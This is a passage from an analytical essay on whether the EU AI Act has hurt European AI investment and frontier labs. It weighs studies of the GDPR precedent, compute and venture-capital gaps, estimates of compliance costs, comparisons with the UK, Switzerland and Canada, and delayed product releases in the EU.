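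Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper under the same title with a stricter design. They compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups at once, such as a weak economy. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in relative terms. The two versions count different things, but both found that American investors became less willing to back European companies on their own.

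Instead, many American investors joined deals that Europeans led. Jia and colleagues found that deals with both American and European investors became about 37% more likely. They suggest that the GDPR made European start-ups harder to judge from a distance, because investors had to work out whether a product was legal and what compliance would cost. A local partner could help with that.

This mechanism could well apply to the AI Act. An American fund considering a European lab also has to judge an unfamiliar law, and frontier labs need large amounts of foreign capital. But the effect would probably not be the same size as the GDPR's. The GDPR covers almost any company that holds personal data, while the GPAI rules cover a small number of model developers. The median European deal in the sample was worth $950,000, so legal advice could take up a noticeable share of it. An investor putting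 hundreds of millions into a lab can easily afford the same advice.

The precedent is most useful on timing. An earlier paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that the harm to European start-ups came mostly after the rollout in 2018, with "considerably lesser effects" in the two years between enactment and enforcement. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because large platforms such as Google, Apple and Facebook announced how they would comply only around the rollout date, and smaller companies that depended on them could not know their own costs until then.

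Something similar may have happened with the AI Act, since model developers got the Code of Practice only weeks before their duties began. If the Act follows the same pattern, most of its effect on investment would come after August 2025, or even after fines became possible in August 2026. The reassuring studies would then cover too early a period to detect it. But the precedent also weakens the study with the most damaging findings, because if the GDPR did little harm to investment in the two years after it became law, the mere proposal of the AI Act is unlikely to have caused a large and immediate fall in start-ups.

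### Why the findings clash

Some of the disagreement may be real, because a law can hurt young companies while leaving established ones unharmed. Research on the GDPR shows the same split. Venture investment fell, but Tomić and Dragičević found that internationally connected privacy patents grew by 70.9% in the EU, against 44.2% in the United States. Privacy patents as a whole grew faster in the United States, by 47.4% against 22.6% in the EU. Findings about even a single law therefore depend on whether researchers count deals or patents, and on which patents they count.

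The studies also make different comparisons. Any comparison with the United States, the world's leading AI market, also reflects the causes of American success. Comparing firms with each other avoids this, but it can't reveal a loss that all of them share. The periods matter just as much, because the patent study stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, while the start-up data include the first year of the boom it set off.

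### Can a law deter before it applies?

Critics of the Act have a good reply to the complaint that these studies look too early. Start-up investors usually expect to hold their stakes for years, so an investor in 2022 had to consider the rules of 2026. KI Verband, the German AI association, reports that 11 of the 15 venture capitalists in the 2022 start-up survey (73%) expected the Act to reduce competitiveness. An investor who believes this may reasonably put money elsewhere before any fines are issued.

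For frontier models, though, investors had little to anticipate until the member states proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022. If those rules in particular deterred investors, the effect should appear in funding decisions from 2023 onwards. The patent comparison and the share-price reaction predate that period, and the start-up data include only one year of it.

Anticipating regulation can also speed up releases. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer with a nearly finished model had a reason to release it sooner.

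A better study would compare investment in European companies that train their own large models with investment in similar companies elsewhere, from 2023 until well after August 2026. But Europe has only a handful of these companies, too few for statistical methods to average out luck. A single large funding round for Mistral could change the result from an apparent collapse in investment to an apparent boom.

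## Compute, capital and the cost of compliance

Europe trailed the United States in digital technology long before anyone drafted the AI Act, so the law's defenders attribute the gap to older causes. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford makes the fullest case for this explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024).

### The structural argument

Bradford gives four reasons why Europe has no Google or Apple. Companies struggle to grow across a market with 24 official languages and differing national laws. Capital markets are shallow, harsh bankruptcy laws make failure costly, and immigration policy does little to attract foreign talent. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, Bradford adds rigid labour markets and the loss of European founders to the United States.

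Capital probably matters most for frontier AI. European start-ups can usually raise early money, but in the late "D" and "E" rounds European venture funding falls by about half relative to American funding. Language matters less than it once did. Amazon, Bradford's example, began by selling English-language books to one large country, whereas an AI lab can sell the same model to customers in dozens of languages.

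Bradford's best evidence is that the EU regulated technology companies lightly until about 2010, yet no European equivalent of Google (founded in 1998) or Facebook (2004) appeared. This shows that light regulation isn't enough to produce such companies, but not that heavy regulation is harmless, because a place can have both too little capital and bad laws. Bradford also notes that the largest American technology companies kept innovating while the EU fined them, but companies of that size can absorb costs that a new lab can't.

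Bradford also argues that without EU laws, companies would face 27 national ones. The argument is persuasive for uses such as hiring, which governments would probably have regulated anyway, but more speculative for GPAI models, since France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for leaving those to self-regulation.

Bradford concedes that it is hard to measure how much each cause matters, and in 2024 she considered it too early to judge AI rules at all. The article argues well against blaming regulation alone, but it does not estimate the Act's effect.

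Both sides cite the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi blames scarce growth capital, the unfinished single market and regulation. He counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later, he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules.

The dispute is partly about which laws to blame. *Constitution of Innovation*, a reform manifesto, criticizes EU "bureaucratization that stifles home-grown innovation", but its remedies include uniform rules across the EU and an optional European company law. Bradford also wants the EU to complete its single market and make bankruptcy law more uniform.

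Some AI ethics scholars defend the Act on other grounds. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that regulation is the foundation of innovation, citing medicine and aviation. They report that the risk of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million. These figures show that flying became much safer, but they are little evidence of how fast engineers invented new aircraft. The researchers also define innovation as *responsible* innovation, so a harmful product that the law prevents wouldn't count as a loss. Accepting that definition still leaves open whether the Act results in fewer European frontier models.

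### How far behind Europe is

The gap in resources is very large. The table combines figures from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). Its model counts come from Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026).

| Measure | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
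| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | about 5% | 72% | about 10% |
| Venture capital for AI, 2020–2025 | €45 billion | €452 billion | not covered |
| Foundation models produced in 2024 | 3 | 40 | 14 |

The computing shares come from different methods. Epoch AI counts chips by where they have ended up since 2022, while Europe 2031 assumes a current share, down from 6–7% in early 2025. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

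Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the capacity of different chips in Nvidia H100s. Europe's five per cent share is about 855,000. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is roughly twice the capacity of all Europe, where American cloud companies own some of the data centres.

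Mistral is much smaller still. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about five times what Mistral had raised in that round, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mistral's data centre outside Paris, announced in June 2025, was to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each does the work of two or three H100s, that is 2–3% of OpenAI's capacity.

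The EU's answer is to build "gigafactories", large public-private computing centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that seven are planned for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so at that price the seven would total slightly less than a gigawatt. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

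The Commission's investment figures also show that Europe has less venture capital overall and puts a smaller share of it into AI. Between 2020 and 2025, total American venture capital was about five times Europe's, and Americans put 34% of theirs into AI, against 18% in Europe. Had Europeans matched the 34%, they would have invested €86 billion in AI, still less than a fifth of what Americans invested in it. The AI Act can hardly explain why Europe has less venture capital overall. It could explain part of the lower share for AI, but so could the fact that the labs raising the largest sums are American.

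One objection to the structural argument, which these figures don't rule out, is that the Act itself may be making capital scarce. If investors avoid European labs because they fear the Act, the funding gap is a result of regulation, and treating the two as separate causes would miss that harm. EU investors' participation in AI deals above €25 million is only 26%, so Europe's larger labs depend heavily on foreign investors, including Americans, who grew more cautious about European start-ups after the GDPR.

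The other objection comes from China. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that the Chinese lab MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, and its rival Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Mistral's 2025 funding round would have paid for several years at the Chinese labs' rate. Money is therefore a good explanation for why Europe has no OpenAI, but a weaker one for why it has so few labs like MiniMax. (MiniMax may have had help: Anthropic accuses it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.)

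### What compliance costs

The compliance figures that people quote most often are for AI systems, such as hiring software, not for training a GPAI model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two of them: up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and as much as €400,000.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does cover models. The Future Society is a non-profit organisation that was using the estimate to argue for stricter rules. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line for the Act's top tier, its assumptions give:

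- €483,000 for internal evaluation, by five extra staff working for four months at San Francisco salaries;
- €138,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

The total compliance cost is about €1 million. For a model ten times as large, it is €1.4 million, because the paperwork costs the same and the cost of evaluations rises slowly with model size.

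This isn't a sound estimate of what the law now requires, because it uses Parliament's draft of June 2023, two years before the Code of Practice, and has no separate item for reporting incidents or protecting the model against theft. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the final rules. The only rough check comes from Rinehart (2025), a critic of a similar New York bill. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* puts first-year compliance at 1,070 to 2,810 hours, somewhat less than the Future Society's estimate of five people working for four months. But Rinehart got those numbers by asking language models, so they deserve little weight.

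The Future Society concludes that compliance would add only 0.42% to the cost of a model trained with 10^25 operations. That percentage is low partly because it assumes a lab spends €234 million on buying its own chips and paying its staff for a year. A lab that rents chips would spend far less on the training run itself. Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run by dividing the number of operations by the chips' actual speed, then multiplying the resulting hours by the rental price. At a quarter of the chips' peak speed and $2.25 an hour, a 10^25 run takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million. Their ranges for speed and price put the cost between $12 million and $56 million.

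The example below assumes that a euro is worth $1.15, a frontier run costs $300 million and a small lab spends $100 million a year. The $300 million is a guess based on Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which puts today's most expensive runs in the "hundreds of millions". The last column multiplies the compliance estimate by ten in case it is far too low.

| What the lab spends | Compliance cost | Share | Share if compliance costs ten times as much |
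|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run, $300 million | $1.6 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Training run at the threshold, $25 million | $1.1 million | 4.5% | 45% |
| Small lab's annual budget, $100 million | $1.1 million | 1.1% | 11% |

For a frontier lab, compliance is a minor expense even in the last column. For the small lab, spending 1% of its budget on compliance is a nuisance, but spending 11% could mean giving up a tenth of its research. Repealing the Act would still not take the small lab to the frontier, because Anthropic spends $11 million on computing in less than three hours.

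The burden on small labs could also grow as training gets cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's law for frontier developers, puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations in the "high tens of millions of dollars". At that rate, a 10^25 run costs less than $10 million, and compliance would add more than a tenth to that even on the Future Society's figures. If the EU leaves its 10^25 threshold unchanged, labs far behind the frontier will have to meet obligations meant for frontier developers.

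### Delay, uncertainty and fines

These sums leave out the costs of delay, which may well be larger. If compliance delays a release by one month, a lab with annual spending of $100 million spends more than $8 million over that month, about seven times the compliance estimate. Some of that money isn't wasted, since staff can work on the next model. But the lab also loses a month of sales in a market where models quickly become outdated.

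Legal risk is harder to price. An investor who saw a 5% chance of a €15 million fine, the maximum for a small lab, would count it as an expected cost of €750,000, almost as much as compliance. The 5% is a guess, and nobody has a good basis for a better one because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the GPAI rules. This uncertainty should shrink as the Commission decides its first cases.

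Labs can avoid the AI Act's top tier by training models just below 10^25 operations, so if they found its duties very burdensome, European models should cluster there. Mistral's Large 2, which Epoch AI believes crossed that threshold in 2024, doesn't fit this pattern, although Mistral released it before the duties applied.

### Does the Act handicap European labs in particular?

American labs have the same duties in Europe, and some Americans think the Act burdens US firms more than European ones. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that US firms pay most of the compliance costs because they supply most of the GPAI models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above 10^25 operations, seven are American and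 one is European.

Nagrath also objects that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, of which perhaps $13 billion came from AI. The article cites the Act's top rate of 7%, which is for banned practices. The maximum for GPAI providers is 3%, so Microsoft could be fined up to about $8.5 billion, still more than half its AI revenue.

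The Act's effect on competition depends on how much compliance costs each firm relative to its size. Nagrath's analysis for ITIF measures the total cost, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that the Act helps European labs against their American rivals. Microsoft could cover the Future Society's figure of €1 million with a few minutes' revenue, while a European lab must spread the same fixed cost over far fewer customers. American firms can therefore pay most of the total while European firms pay a larger share of what they earn.

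The large labs had also already done some of the work needed to comply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches the draft Code's safety measures with published documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Published policies don't prove compliance, but a lab with a safety team and a testing routine has less to add than one that still has to hire its first evaluator.

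European labs also depend more on the EU market. An American lab can release at home first, but Mistral sells itself to governments and companies as the European alternative, so releasing in Europe later would undermine its pitch. This disadvantage is limited, because American chatbots have more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, according to Nagrath, so their makers also have a lot to lose by staying away.

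American labs' home advantage is also shrinking as states legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI bills in California, New York and elsewhere share core priorities with international approaches. But California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a lab whose model falls between the two thresholds has top-tier duties in the EU and none under California's law.

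### Countries without an AI Act

If the Act were the main obstacle, similar countries without such a law should be doing much better. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada are the obvious comparisons because none had a general AI law when the EU's duties for general-purpose AI began in August 2025. Britain relied on its existing regulators. Its government had promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not yet brought a bill to Parliament. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to adapt its laws sector by sector. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

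Critics of the Act can point to Britain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed 41 large-scale models from the UK in 2025 and 45 from the whole EU, which has more than six times as many people. Britain's lead per person owes a great deal to Google DeepMind, which began in London in 2010, when Britain was in the EU, and has belonged to Google since 2014. Britain also kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its example suggests that a rich American owner helps a lab more than light regulation does.

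Canada has some of the world's best-known AI researchers and easy access to American investors, but its leading model developer, Cohere, is closer in size to Mistral than to OpenAI. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a large open model, Apertus, in September 2025. They trained it with somewhat less than 10^25 operations and designed it with the EU Act's transparency rules in mind, although Swiss law didn't require that.

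These cases show that having no AI Act is not enough to produce an independent frontier lab. They can't show that the Act is harmless, because labs in all three countries have to follow it if they sell in the EU, so it may be holding them back too. Three countries is also a very small sample, and they differ from the EU in much more than AI law.

### Models and features that came late

Late releases are the best evidence that EU law affects access to frontier AI. Meta's assistant and smart glasses, discussed earlier, are two of several examples.

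| Product | What happened in the EU | Law that the company or regulator named |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude app | Arrived in May 2024, ten months after the US and UK | None in particular |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence excluded EU companies from September 2024 | GDPR |
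| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after the US | None in particular |

Nobody blamed the AI Act for any of these, but they all began before its GPAI duties applied, so the Act could still delay a model. Releases since August 2025 will be useful evidence if a company names a particular duty and says how long it took to meet.

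Some delays had little to do with EU law. Sora was also late in Britain and Switzerland. Canada got Bard and Claude after the EU did, and Google was in a dispute with the Canadian government over payments for news at the time. Claude's delay is harder for defenders of EU regulation to explain, because Britain had the app ten months before the EU did, although their privacy rules were very similar.

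Meta's decision probably mattered most to developers, because it denied European companies a free model to build on. It may also have helped the European lab Mistral, which released Pixtral, its own open model for processing images, in the same month that Meta shut EU companies out.
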